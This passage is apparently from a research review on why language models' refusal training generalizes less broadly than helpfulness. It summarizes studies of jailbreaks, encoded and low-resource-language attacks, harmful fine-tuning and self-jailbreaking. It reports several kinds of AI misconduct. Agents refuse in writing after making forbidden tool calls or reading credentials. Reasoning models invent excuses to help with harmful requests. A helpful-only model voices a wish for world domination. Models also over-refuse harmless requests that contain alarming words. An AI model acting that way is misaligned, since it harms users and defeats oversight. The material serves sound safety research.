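| Harmful, disguised | Refuses | Helps |
| Harmless, with an alarming word | Helps | Refuses |

Under the resemblance rule, the model refuses someone who wants to know how to poison the rats in a barn. Yet the rule can have high average accuracy. If 1,000 later requests include 940 that are ordinary and harmless, 30 that are plainly harmful, 10 that are harmful but disguised, and 20 that are harmless but contain an alarming word, the rule handles 970 of them correctly, or 97%, but helps with a quarter of the harmful requests.

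Developers can try to fix these failures by adding disguised harmful requests to the training data. For each new disguise, they also have to include harmless requests for the model to answer. If they add 50 harmful requests in an encoding and no harmless ones, for example, the model can fit the new data by refusing everything encoded.

The data do not determine which rule a network will learn. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) analyses how a network might come to learn one or the other. When training makes a refusal more likely on one prompt, the effect on another prompt depends on how similarly the network processes the two. Refusals therefore spread easily among toxic prompts, and they also spread somewhat to ordinary prompts, where the probability of refusal reached about 10% partway through training. Prompts can be similar in this sense without sharing words. If a network already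 groups requests by the harm they could do, the requests that resemble its training refusals will mostly be the harmful ones, and the two rules will seldom give different results.

The responses that developers train models on may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements with training on rationales. Models trained only on rationales had lower false-refusal rates at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples.

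### Where helpfulness comes in

People sometimes summarise these theories by saying that jailbreaks exploit a model's helpfulness. That is only partly true of either.

Under the competing-objectives theory, much of the pressure to continue may come from fluency, which the model learns in pretraining. The −6.9 in the worked example could come entirely from the statistics of ordinary text, in which case a model with no helpfulness training would be under the same pressure. InstructGPT is a less clear case because its penalty measured distance from the supervised model, which had already received some helpfulness training. That model's log-odds of refusing were GPT-3's plus any change from imitating labelers' answers. To attribute the failure to helpfulness, a researcher would have to show that this change, or the reward for following instructions, accounts for a substantial part of it.

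They would also have to show that a tendency had extended too far. Following an innocuous instruction about style is well within what helpfulness training covers, so a model that follows one has not misgeneralized. The misgeneralization would have to occur later in the same response, when the model helps with the harmful request.

Mismatched generalization needs a different addition, because it is basically a claim about capabilities, and a model can understand a request without answering it. The ability to read an encoding or a rare language comes from pretraining, but the theory must also explain the habit of answering. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could perform tasks in other languages and on computer code, although it needed more careful prompting and did not usually follow instructions there. Helpfulness training made InstructGPT follow them more readily, so it had evidently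 extended the habit of answering to inputs that GPT-3 could already handle. Wei and colleagues draw on the same idea when they write that instruction-following fine-tuning can generalize better than safety fine-tuning.

The comparison in that remark makes either theory a claim about misgeneralized helpfulness. For that claim to hold, helpfulness training must make the model more likely to answer unusual requests, and refusal training must have a weaker effect on the same requests. Successful jailbreaks alone cannot show this, so researchers have to vary the fine-tuning to test it.

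### Shallow dispositions

*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) gives a rival explanation from philosophy. Millière agrees that many of the most effective jailbreaks exploit a conflict between norms, usually helpfulness and harmlessness. But people also face conflicting norms every day, and he doubts they would fall for most of these prompts. He thinks models lack a way to resolve the conflict.

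He borrows a distinction from the philosopher W. D. Ross. A prima facie duty counts for something, but other duties can outweigh it, and an all-things-considered duty is what remains after a person has weighed them. Someone who has promised to meet a friend and then has the chance to prevent a serious accident has a prima facie duty to do each, and most people can see that preventing the accident matters more. An employee who gets an urgent request from a supposed colleague for access to a sensitive system can likewise stop to consider the consequences, the rules and other ways to help.

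Millière argues that preference training gives a model nothing comparable. It reinforces dispositions to respond in certain ways to certain inputs, and these carry over only to similar inputs. A model trained to refuse questions about building a bomb will probably refuse questions about building a missile too. When a prompt activates two dispositions at once, its wording and framing determine which is stronger. The training is also shallow in another sense, because it makes the underlying capabilities harder to reach without removing them. Developers can patch each jailbreak as it appears, but people will keep finding new ones.

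One objection is that the model fails to notice how implausible the user's story is. Millière answers that models can identify such stories as odd when asked. Some jailbreaks also use plausible situations, such as a student practising for a debate, where the conflict would exist even if the story were true. His answer is fairly convincing evidence that models can recognize implausible stories, but it doesn't show that they apply this knowledge while responding to the request. Failing to apply it could itself result from poor generalization.

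Researchers could test Millière's diagnosis against misgeneralized helpfulness. On his account, helpfulness has no special status, and the model follows whichever norm the prompt makes most prominent. Stressing danger in a prompt should therefore cause needless refusals about as easily as stressing the user's need causes harmful help. If helpfulness instead generalizes further than refusal, equally strong prompts should push the model towards helping more easily than towards refusing.

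His comparison with people has a weakness, because he cites no experiment that tests people and models with matched attacks. He also concedes that con artists exploit the same kinds of conflict, especially when the target is tired or rushed. An attacker can try a model thousands of times, whereas an employee would probably become suspicious after a few strange calls.

The main reply to Millière is that developers can train deliberation directly. He considered reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and found them still vulnerable. His main evidence was DeepSeek R1, whose reasoning sometimes included a safety concern before the model complied anyway. He suggests that real deliberation would require a model to detect conflicts between norms reliably, assess how much each norm matters in the situation, resolve the conflict on principle and act on the conclusion.

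But DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning largely on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, so its failures are weak evidence about models trained to reason about harm. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models to reason about written safety policies. Millière calls it promising, although some jailbreaks still worked on the first model trained this way. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports greater robustness in a model trained to examine unsafe readings of a request without letting them determine the response. It concludes that models need to learn how to resolve ambiguity, which is close to what Millière recommends.

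These methods weaken his claim that current techniques are fundamentally inadequate, a claim aimed mainly at preference training on finished responses. They leave open whether the models deliberate in his sense or have learned a longer and more flexible disposition. A model that could weigh norms should handle many conflicts unlike any in its training data, while one that had learned to produce suitable-looking reasoning would again do well only on familiar cases.

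### The argument about scale

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data alone will not fix either problem. They say scale will not resolve competing objectives because the fault lies in what training optimises. The log-odds formula partly supports them, since model size does not appear in it, but a larger model could still change the quantities that do. A better reward model might detect more disguised harm and widen the reward difference, and a better text predictor might assign an even higher probability to an answer following a cooperative opening. The formula does not determine which effect would be greater.

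The conflict may be built into the usual training method, but a developer could adjust its strength without making the model larger. Raising the reward for refusing or lowering β would strengthen the reward term. But the model would then also refuse more firmly wherever the reward model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, and a lower β would give it more freedom to exploit the reward model's other errors. Wei and colleagues suggest bringing human values into pretraining, which would instead change the reference model's odds. Su and colleagues also trace a weakness to the reinforcement-learning objective, and report that a modified version made models more resistant to jailbreaks without making training more expensive.

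According to the mismatched generalization theory, every new capability creates new kinds of input for refusals to cover. GPT-4 could follow encoded instructions that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read, and it applied fewer safeguards to them than to plain text. Since users can combine unusual forms, the number of cases grows much faster than the number of capabilities. This is a good reason not to expect larger models to become safe automatically, but it does not show that they will become less safe, because greater scale might also help a model recognise harm in forms it has never seen. The outcome depends on whether refusal extends to new inputs as quickly as competence does, and a comparison of two models from 2023 cannot settle that.

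Later models are hard to use as a test because developers changed their safety training along with other things. OpenAI used refusal training for o3 and safe completions for GPT-5 Thinking, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) notes that the two models also differ in architecture, data and general capability. An improvement from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking is therefore compatible with the claim that scale *alone* would not have helped. To isolate the effect of safety training, the researchers trained a separate pair of models that differed only in that respect.

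Wei and colleagues conclude that developers may need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A weaker model acting as a filter cannot recognise a harmful request in an encoding it cannot read, and human labelers may need help with such material too. This holds for any filter that has to understand what it approves. A cruder filter could protect the model by blocking everything it fails to understand, but it would also refuse harmless encoded requests. A filter could also check the response instead of the request, which would work as long as the response was in plain language.

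Parity between safety mechanisms and capabilities would not be enough if competing objectives are part of the problem. A model could in principle recognise any harm that it is able to explain, but whether it then refuses depends on how training weighted that recognition against everything that favours an answer.

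## Tests of finished models

Researchers outside AI companies can rarely see or change how models are trained, but they can send requests to a finished model and record which it refuses. They can find out how far the refusals extend by asking for the same harmful thing in several forms. Wei and colleagues did this in 2023 to test their two theories. Later studies have looked at other languages and at models that operate software tools.

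### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Wei and colleagues tested three models from the spring of 2023: GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main set of 32 harmful requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, so it covered behaviour the companies had already tried to train away. They sent each request plainly and in up to 29 altered forms. They read the answers themselves and labelled each one as a refusal, a harmful answer or unclear. An answer was unclear if the model had misunderstood the request or strayed from it. They also sent one harmless question in every form to check that the model could still answer.

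When the researchers made the 32 requests without altering them, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each gave a harmful answer to one, and Claude v1.3 gave none. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 30 of the requests when the researchers used the most effective altered form, which combined several simpler ones. Every model gave a harmful answer to every request in at least one form.

For a second set, the researchers had GPT-4 write harmful requests and kept 317 that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused in plain form. They did not look at this set until they had finished collecting data. At least one of the three best forms worked on 96% of these requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude v1.3. These successes are jailbreaks in the narrow sense, because both models had refused the plain requests.

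### Changing a single instruction

To test the competing-objectives theory, Wei and colleagues replaced the conflicting opening in one jailbreak with a neutral one and reversed the style rules in another. These are the numbers of harmful answers out of 32.

| Model | Conflicting opening | Neutral opening | Restrictive style rules | Reversed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 (22%) | 2 (6%) | 8 (25%) | 0 |
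| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 (28%) | 1 (3%) | 9 (28%) | 0 |
| Claude v1.3 | 0 | 0 | 5 (16%) | 0 |

Both versions of a jailbreak used the same 32 requests, so only the requests with different outcomes help to compare them. For GPT-4 and the style rules, eight requests had different outcomes, and all eight favoured the restrictive version. If the change of instruction made no difference, each of the eight would be equally likely to favour either version, and all eight would favour the same one less than 1% of the time. The evidence for this contrast is therefore fairly strong.

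The evidence for a difference between the openings is weak on GPT-4, where the original worked on seven requests and the neutral one on two. If those two were among the seven, five requests came out differently, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. If none overlapped, nine came out differently and the figure is 18%. The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is clearer and would arise by chance at most about 2% of the time. Claude v1.3 allows no comparison, because the original version never worked on it.

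Reversing the style rules removed a conflict, but the new rules also invited the model to apologise, which may have pushed it towards refusing. That push could account for very little of the gap, because GPT-4 answered only one of the 32 requests when asked plainly. The content of the instruction clearly mattered, as the competing-objectives theory predicts. The counts don't show whether the pressure to answer came from training to follow instructions or from the tendency to continue text fluently.

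### Encoded requests and larger models

Wei and colleagues encoded the 32 requests to test mismatched generalization. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one harmful answer (3%) and 29 unclear ones, and it failed the harmless question. GPT-4 gave 11 harmful answers (34%) and answered the harmless question correctly.

However, GPT-4 still refused the other 21. The 34% also comes from a version in which both the request and the answer were to be in code. When Wei and colleagues encoded only the request, GPT-4 gave three harmful answers and refused 28 times, which is not much worse than its record on plain requests. Its refusals had therefore carried over to most encoded requests, and the larger gap appeared only when the answer was also to be in code. Wei and colleagues inferred that whether a model refuses depends partly on what it has already written in its answer. The encoding is therefore a less pure example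 of a gap in refusal training than it first appears.

Larger models resisted some jailbreaks better than smaller ones. Four role-play prompts that were popular online got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo in 108 of 128 attempts, and from GPT-4 in 57. OpenAI had also improved GPT-4's safety training, so size alone may not explain this drop in harmful answers or the rise with encoded requests.

In Wei and colleagues' detailed results, Claude v1.3 gave only three harmful answers to the same role-play prompts, all under one prompt, although they write that it refused them all. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. The model may have learned to refuse that style of prompt whatever the user was asking for, since it also failed to correctly answer the harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn", under two of the four role-play prompts. One harmless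 question is weak evidence for this. The evidence is stronger that the training did not extend to other types of jailbreak, since a harmful request placed among unrelated tasks still worked 15 times out of 32.

### Other languages

Developers have claimed that safety training generalizes across languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) examined this claim in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with public parameters. It studied the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken to make refusals more or less likely. Earlier work had found that a refusal direction taken from one language controlled refusals in others almost perfectly, but transferred poorly to Yoruba, the only language in that work with very little training text.

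Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Patterns from languages in which the model was at least partly aligned controlled refusals broadly across other languages, but those from languages in which it was strongly misaligned did not reliably control refusals in any language tested. Ivanova concludes that transfer is "graded rather than binary", and that people who use the least-resourced languages may have weaker protection. Ivanova manipulated the internal activity of one model, so the result is indirect evidence of what someone writing in Bashkir would experience.

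### From chat to tools

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which can act through tools as well as write answers. To use a tool, the model writes a structured command that other software carries out, for example to fetch a web page, open a patient's record or transfer money. Developers have mostly trained and tested refusals on written answers, so tool use is a good way to test whether refusal generalizes as broadly as helpfulness.

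In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 sets of matched harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law to compare chat with tool use. Each set contained roughly the same request in chat, with tools available, and with tools available plus added pressure. They used fixed rules to check every tool call for forbidden features, such as a missing authorization or a demand for protected data. The rules wrongly marked only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs as unsafe.

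The third column of the table below shows the paper's main measure, the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available and no pressure was added. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows the same share for requests the model did not refuse in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
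|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made unsafe tool calls less often for requests it had refused in chat, so refusals carried over to some extent. They carried over very little in Qwen3-14B, whose rate of unsafe calls was only ten percentage points lower for requests it had refused. The low figures for Command R 7B are not especially reassuring, because it seldom used tools at all. It made a call on only 40% of harmless requests and 11% of harmful ones, and all of its calls on harmful requests were unsafe.

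The size of the gap is uncertain because the chat requests did not mention tools, while the other versions named specific ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that either the change in wording or the availability of tools could have weakened the refusals. They also found that adding a safety reminder to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, reduced the figure for Gemma from 25% to 3% and for Llama from 37% to 11%. Because a reminder adds no training, these models were already able to withhold most of the unsafe calls but did not do so by default, unless the reminder discouraged all tool use. Even with the reminder, Qwen3-14B made an unsafe call on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

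Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, avoided part of the wording problem. They gave each agent one tool, which fetched a web page, and always supplied the page's address. Only the task differed. The user wanted either to use the page for something harmful or to get a summary of it. Three closed models fetched the page for 21–44% of the harmful requests and 93–99% of the harmless ones. For seven smaller open models, the figures were 8–90% and at least 95%. All ten models therefore took the task into account when deciding whether to fetch the page, but some did so only slightly.

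Fetching a page does no harm by itself, so Nawal and colleagues also scored the answers. On average, about three-quarters of the open models' answers were harmful once they had fetched the page. Mistral-7B fetched the page least often, but in 64.5% of the 273 cases where it did not, it still gave a harmful answer based on what it had learned in training.

In the same study, the researchers tested the effect of wording. They split each of 147 harmful requests into a topic (such as a controlled substance), an operation (such as explaining how to produce it) and a modifier asking for detail, then replaced or removed each part. Changing the operation altered the rate of tool use by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the modifier. The order was the same in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, where changing the operation altered the rate by 23 to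 51 points.

The requested operation mattered more than the topic, which suggests that these models refuse more because of what the user wants done than because the subject is alarming. That is closer to the rule their developers intended. But certain verbs might trigger refusals just as certain nouns do, and the models varied a great deal. The operation changed Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by 40 points, while in Mistral-7B the effect was small and in the opposite direction.

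### Refusing in words while acting

An agent can also refuse a request in writing and carry it out in the same exchange. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models from around the start of 2026 in simulated workplaces, where the forbidden action was usually opening sensitive records. Most of the requests used a jailbreak technique. All six models sometimes refused in writing after making the forbidden tool call. GPT-5.2 did so in 21% of runs under ordinary instructions, and no other model exceeded 8%. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals (79%) accompanied a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

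Cartagena and Teixeira scored the model's final message, written after it had finished using the tools, so the model may have opened a record, seen what it contained and only then declined to pass it on. That is a serious fault in an agent with access to medical files, but it differs from deciding to refuse and then acting anyway. The tool call and the refusal also came from the same run, so these figures don't measure how often a request that fails in chat succeeds with tools.

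The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. A keyword-based classifier, whose error rate is unknown, flagged 222 of 254 failures as cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had acknowledged the risk before acting. In one run, the model identified the prompt as an attempt at manipulation and wrote that it should not help to bypass security. It then tried to read four sets of production credentials, on the grounds that the tools' own access controls would determine whether the user had permission. This run, at least, is hard to describe as a failure to notice danger.

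### Compliance without an adversary

Models give many harmful answers without being tricked. In Gupta and colleagues' tests of tool requests, most of the failures already occurred without added pressure. On requests that the models had refused in chat, pressure raised the rate of unsafe tool calls from 52% to 66% for Qwen3-14B and from 29% to 35% for Mistral-7B. The rate stayed the same for Llama and Command R and fell slightly for Gemma.

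In *When helpfulness backfires*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would comply with a misleading medical request whose author might mean no harm. They chose 50 drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name. For each drug, they asked models to write a persuasive letter saying that the brand-name version had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead. The two are the same drug, so the letter would make no sense and could mislead patients. OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied all 50 times. Llama3-8B complied 47 times, and Llama3-70B, the most resistant, rejected 21 requests.

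Chen and colleagues conclude that the models put helpfulness ahead of logic even though they had the knowledge to see the mistake. They cite their earlier study, in which the same models matched brand and generic names almost perfectly. The new experiment adds some support, because when the prompt gave the models permission to reject the request, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. That permission added no facts about drugs, so these two models apparently knew enough already, unless it made them more likely to refuse any request.

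When the prompt also told the models to recall what they knew about the two drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 requests and gave the right reason. Llama3-8B began rejecting most requests without identifying the error, so it may have learned from the prompt that a refusal was welcome but not why.

The researchers then fine-tuned the two smallest models on 300 examples of rejecting such requests. On cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o-mini's rejections rose from 12 to 100 out of 100, and Llama3-8B's from 30 to 99. The tendency also spread to requests about singers, writers and places with two names, and to some reasonable requests. Of 20 reasonable requests, the tuned GPT-4o-mini fulfilled 15 and the tuned Llama3-8B 12, although both always explained why they had declined.

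These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers may not have intended them to refuse to write such a letter. A model could also have treated the task as an exercise in persuasive writing. The study is strong evidence that a model can have relevant knowledge and fail to use it when a user asks for something else. It is weaker evidence that helpfulness training was responsible, because it did not compare the five models with one that lacked such training.

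### Refusals and external filters

Jailbreaks have become harder to find, at least for some systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of government tests. The testers found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. But for requests about biological misuse, finding one took 40 times as much expert time in one model as in another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, and that protection still varies widely between systems.

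The 40-fold increase does not measure how well refusals generalize. If a company adds a good external filter, testers will need much longer to get a harmful answer, even if the model behind the filter responds exactly as before. The filter may still be the better way to protect the public.

Cartagena and Teixeira measured the protection provided by outside software separately from that provided by the model's own behaviour. In some runs, software blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without it, with no difference larger than 4.5 percentage points. But the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and revealed personal data fell by between 6 and 31 points, depending on the model, so the system became safer with little change in the model's own behaviour. The software may still have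 had a small deterrent effect, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

### Different training, the same answers

These tests can locate the point at which a model stops refusing, but several training histories could have put it there. For example, GPT-4's encoded harmful answers could have come mainly from helpfulness training or from pretraining. They could also have come from faulty feedback, if OpenAI's reward model could not decode the text and scored harmful answers as highly as refusals. The answers would look the same to a researcher in all three cases.

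Results from tool use are also hard to interpret because developers train models specifically to call tools, perhaps mostly on harmless tasks. A model's readiness to call tools could then come directly from that training rather than generalize from chat. Its refusals would still have failed to carry over from chat, but that would not show that helpfulness generalizes further than refusal.

Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned some models, on a small scale, to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no examples of refusing to use a tool. Some of the tuned models stopped using tools properly even for harmless tasks. In the three cases where normal tool use survived, harmful tool calls became less frequent but did not disappear. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Because they knew what they had added to the training, they could still trace the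 change in tool use to the training on text refusals.

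## Training experiments

Researchers who control a model's fine-tuning can compare how far training to help and training to refuse each generalize to unfamiliar requests. In experiments so far, models trained to help with a narrow set of requests have also helped with a wide range of others. Models have also refused requests they were never trained to refuse, and have continued to refuse after researchers tried to remove the behavior.

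### Training a model to comply with everything

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study by researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, examined helpful-only models. Developers need these models to test for dangerous abilities, because an ordinary assistant would refuse many of the test questions.

The researchers began with five existing models. Three were helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The fourth, Jinx 32B, was a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B. The fifth was a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B whose makers had removed the refusal direction, the internal pattern that controls refusals.

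They then made their own helpful-only models from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, which had all already been trained for harmlessness. The researchers first trained each model to imitate answers that complied with harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying. They mixed in mathematics problems to preserve its general abilities. As a control, they repeated the imitation stage with the same amount of harmless data in place of the harmful examples. Harmful compliance stayed low in the control models, so the change came from the compliance examples rather than from additional fine-tuning alone.

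The compliance examples were all in English, but the Qwen models still complied at high rates when the researchers translated harmful requests into Chinese. The models also refused fewer questions in both languages on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, although the basic version of the training included no data aimed at censorship.

The training mainly took away a tendency to refuse, rather than spreading help from one language to another, since the models could already answer questions in Chinese. If training in English made refusals disappear in Chinese, refusals in the two languages presumably depended on something they shared. The result is therefore also evidence that refusal had already generalized across both languages. Chinese is an easy case because Qwen models are trained on a great deal of Chinese text. Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik suggest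 that less common languages would be harder.

Compliance training also left much of the original behaviour in place. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did. When users questioned them about a harmful answer, Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret and called the answer inappropriate, and the researchers' own models did so very often. The models had learned to help with harmful requests without learning to endorse doing so, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that helpfulness had become their goal. However, what a model says about an answer is weak evidence of why it gave that answer.

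Stronger evidence against that idea is that most of the existing models still helped with harmful requests when the system prompt explicitly told them to refuse, although they obeyed other system prompts. A model that had simply learned to follow instructions would have refused. The researchers suggest that these models may just have broken refusal mechanisms.

Removing refusals did not guarantee useful answers. The ordinary Qwen3.5-35B-A3B refused 21% of the politically sensitive questions and gave the party's position on another 72.5%. The version without the refusal direction refused none, but gave the party's position on 96.5%.

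Some of the bad behavior had little to do with helpfulness. Jinx suggested dangerous or criminal actions to users and expressed a wish for world domination. Most of the existing models also supported users who described delusions. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where narrow training makes a model behave badly in general. A commenter on the post who had run similar experiments reported that training answers written as plain instructions caused much less misalignment than obedient or enthusiastic ones. If that holds up, models may learn as much from an answer's attitude as from its compliance.

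The researchers reduced several of these problems by adding training on a written description of a helpful-only character. The resulting models expressed less regret and more often followed a system prompt that told them to refuse, while still complying with harmful requests by default. But the researchers had to specify particular behaviours, such as obeying that kind of system prompt, because a general description did not produce them. Even the most thoroughly trained version often said, when asked, that it had been trained to be harmless. A consistent disposition to help seems to need separate, deliberate training.

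### Instruction following learned from mathematics

In another set of experiments, the same researchers started with base models, which are text predictors that have not yet been fine-tuned as assistants. They taught these models to follow instructions, using only transcripts about harmless mathematics. The models also followed instructions on other subjects. InstructGPT's French story and its answers about computer code had already suggested that this could happen, but InstructGPT was trained on many kinds of task rather than a single subject.

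However, some of the base models often refused harmful requests after this training, even though it included no refusals. Under the simplest version of the claim about helpfulness, they would have answered, since they had learned to follow instructions without exception. The researchers concluded that many base models lean strongly towards helpful, honest and harmless behaviour before any fine-tuning.

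That leaning probably comes from pretraining text, which now includes many conversations with AI assistants and discussions of how they behave. Training on mathematics may have led the models to adopt the assistant role as that text depicts it, including refusals. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and its training data would have included very little text of this kind, so a newer base model given InstructGPT's training might decline to explain shoplifting. This possibility also weakens the view of refusal as an added layer.

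Only some of the base models behaved this way, and results can differ even within one training run. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took copies of models saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to write insecure code. Some copies became measurably more misaligned in general, while others became slightly safer. How far a behaviour spreads therefore depends on the state of the model as well as on the fine-tuning examples.

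### Harmless data that weakens refusals

The control in the helpful-only study seems to conflict with research going back to 2023, when, according to later papers, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. This matters in practice because companies often fine-tune an assistant for their own purposes after its developer has trained it to refuse.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of when this happens. They fine-tuned three small models that already refused harmful requests, usually on 1,000 examples at a time. A judge model then scored the responses to new harmful requests from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). After training on ordinary examples from Alpaca-Cleaned, a public set of instructions and answers, the models averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 on the main test set. This agrees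 with the control in the helpful-only study. Training on openly harmful examples raised the averages to between 4.59 and 4.74.

The researchers next reworded harmless requests to make the models more likely to refuse them, and paired the new versions with the original harmless answers. A screening model flagged none of these examples as harmful, but training on them still raised the average scores to between 2.08 and 2.82. The models had learned to answer requests they would previously have refused, and this carried over to requests they should have kept refusing.

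In a more controlled version, Wang and colleagues took 100 harmless examples and wrote four versions of each request, keeping the answers the same. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four sets. After training on each set, its average score on harmful requests was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. Training on the original wording left the score at 1.00. The answers were identical, so they cannot explain the differences. The more often a set trained the model to answer requests it would have refused, the more it weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests. However, the researchers ran each condition only once.

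Overriding a model's refusals in training was not always enough to make it stop refusing harmful requests. Wang and colleagues also inserted four alarming words into each of a set of harmless requests. When they scattered the words through each request, the model initially refused 91% of the harmless requests, and after training it failed to refuse 69% of harmful ones. When they put the same words together at the end, it initially refused 94% of the harmless requests, but after training it failed to refuse 5% of harmful ones. They think the model learned to ignore words in a predictable place, which let it fit the training data without changing its refusals elsewhere.

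Refusal training can have the same problem when alarming words are enough to identify the harmful examples. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that training on refusal statements encourages models to rely on superficial cues. Helpfulness and refusal may both generalize broadly when no narrower rule fits the training examples. If so, helpfulness could generalize more broadly than refusal because ordinary tasks have little in common on the surface, whereas harmful requests often share obvious features.

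Fine-tuning on mathematics alone can weaken a model's refusals. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 95.5% to 81.0%, averaged over five runs, and its refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 19.8% to 7.3%. The odds of refusing fell about fivefold for harmful requests and threefold for harmless ones, so the change looks like mostly a general loss of caution, with a smaller loss in the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart.

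Heimann and Jacob also tested Llama-3.2-3B, which Wang and colleagues had used. The model still refused nearly all harmful requests after training on mathematics, but training it on Alpaca with the same recipe roughly halved its refusals.

| Study | Starting model | Harmless training data | Result on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* | Models already trained to refuse | Same amount as the compliance data | Compliance stayed low |
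| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Alpaca-Cleaned | Average harm score 1.04 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Reworded to invite refusal | Average harm score 2.56 |
| Heimann and Jacob | Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 97.8% refused |
| Heimann and Jacob | Llama-3.2-3B | Alpaca | 49.6% refused |
| Heimann and Jacob | Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 81.0% refused |

The results in the second and fifth rows differ sharply, although both experiments used the same model and closely related data. The difference in scoring explains little, because an average of 1.04 on a scale that starts at 1 means nearly all responses were clear refusals. The choice of test questions could explain more, since Wang and colleagues' model averaged 1.68 and 1.50 on two other sets of harmful requests after the same training. The cleaned and original versions of Alpaca also differ, and the two teams may have trained for different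 lengths of time.

The amount of training seems to matter. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with several methods, then tested it with jailbreaks. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of training, the methods left the model about equally vulnerable. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, jailbreaks worked considerably more often on the model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A study that stopped early could therefore miss a weakening of refusals that appears with longer training.

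This resolves most of the apparent conflict. The control in the helpful-only study shows that compliance examples weaken refusals far more than an equal amount of harmless data does, but it does not rule out a slow loss of refusals over longer training on harmless data. The study also used mostly newer and larger models, whose refusals may be harder to weaken than those of models with three billion parameters.

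The evidence for the claim about misgeneralized helpfulness is mixed. In several of these experiments, training led models to give harmful help even though it never rewarded them for doing so, as expected if the claim is true. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on ordinary helpful answers had almost no effect unless the model would otherwise have refused to give them.

### Reasoning past a refusal

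Developers have weakened refusals much more by training models to write out long reasoning. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested models trained this way on mathematics, code or similar problems. Before this training, the models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of plainly worded harmful requests. Afterwards, they gave unsafe answers to between 60% and 95%. The threshold for counting an answer as unsafe was 2 on a harm scale from 1 to 5, so many of these answers may have been only mildly harmful.

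In 20% to 60% of the unsafe cases, the model's reasoning included an excuse for helping. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences. Others treated a request as hypothetical or meant for fiction. The users had not suggested any of this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the excuses resemble the stories people tell models to get around refusals.

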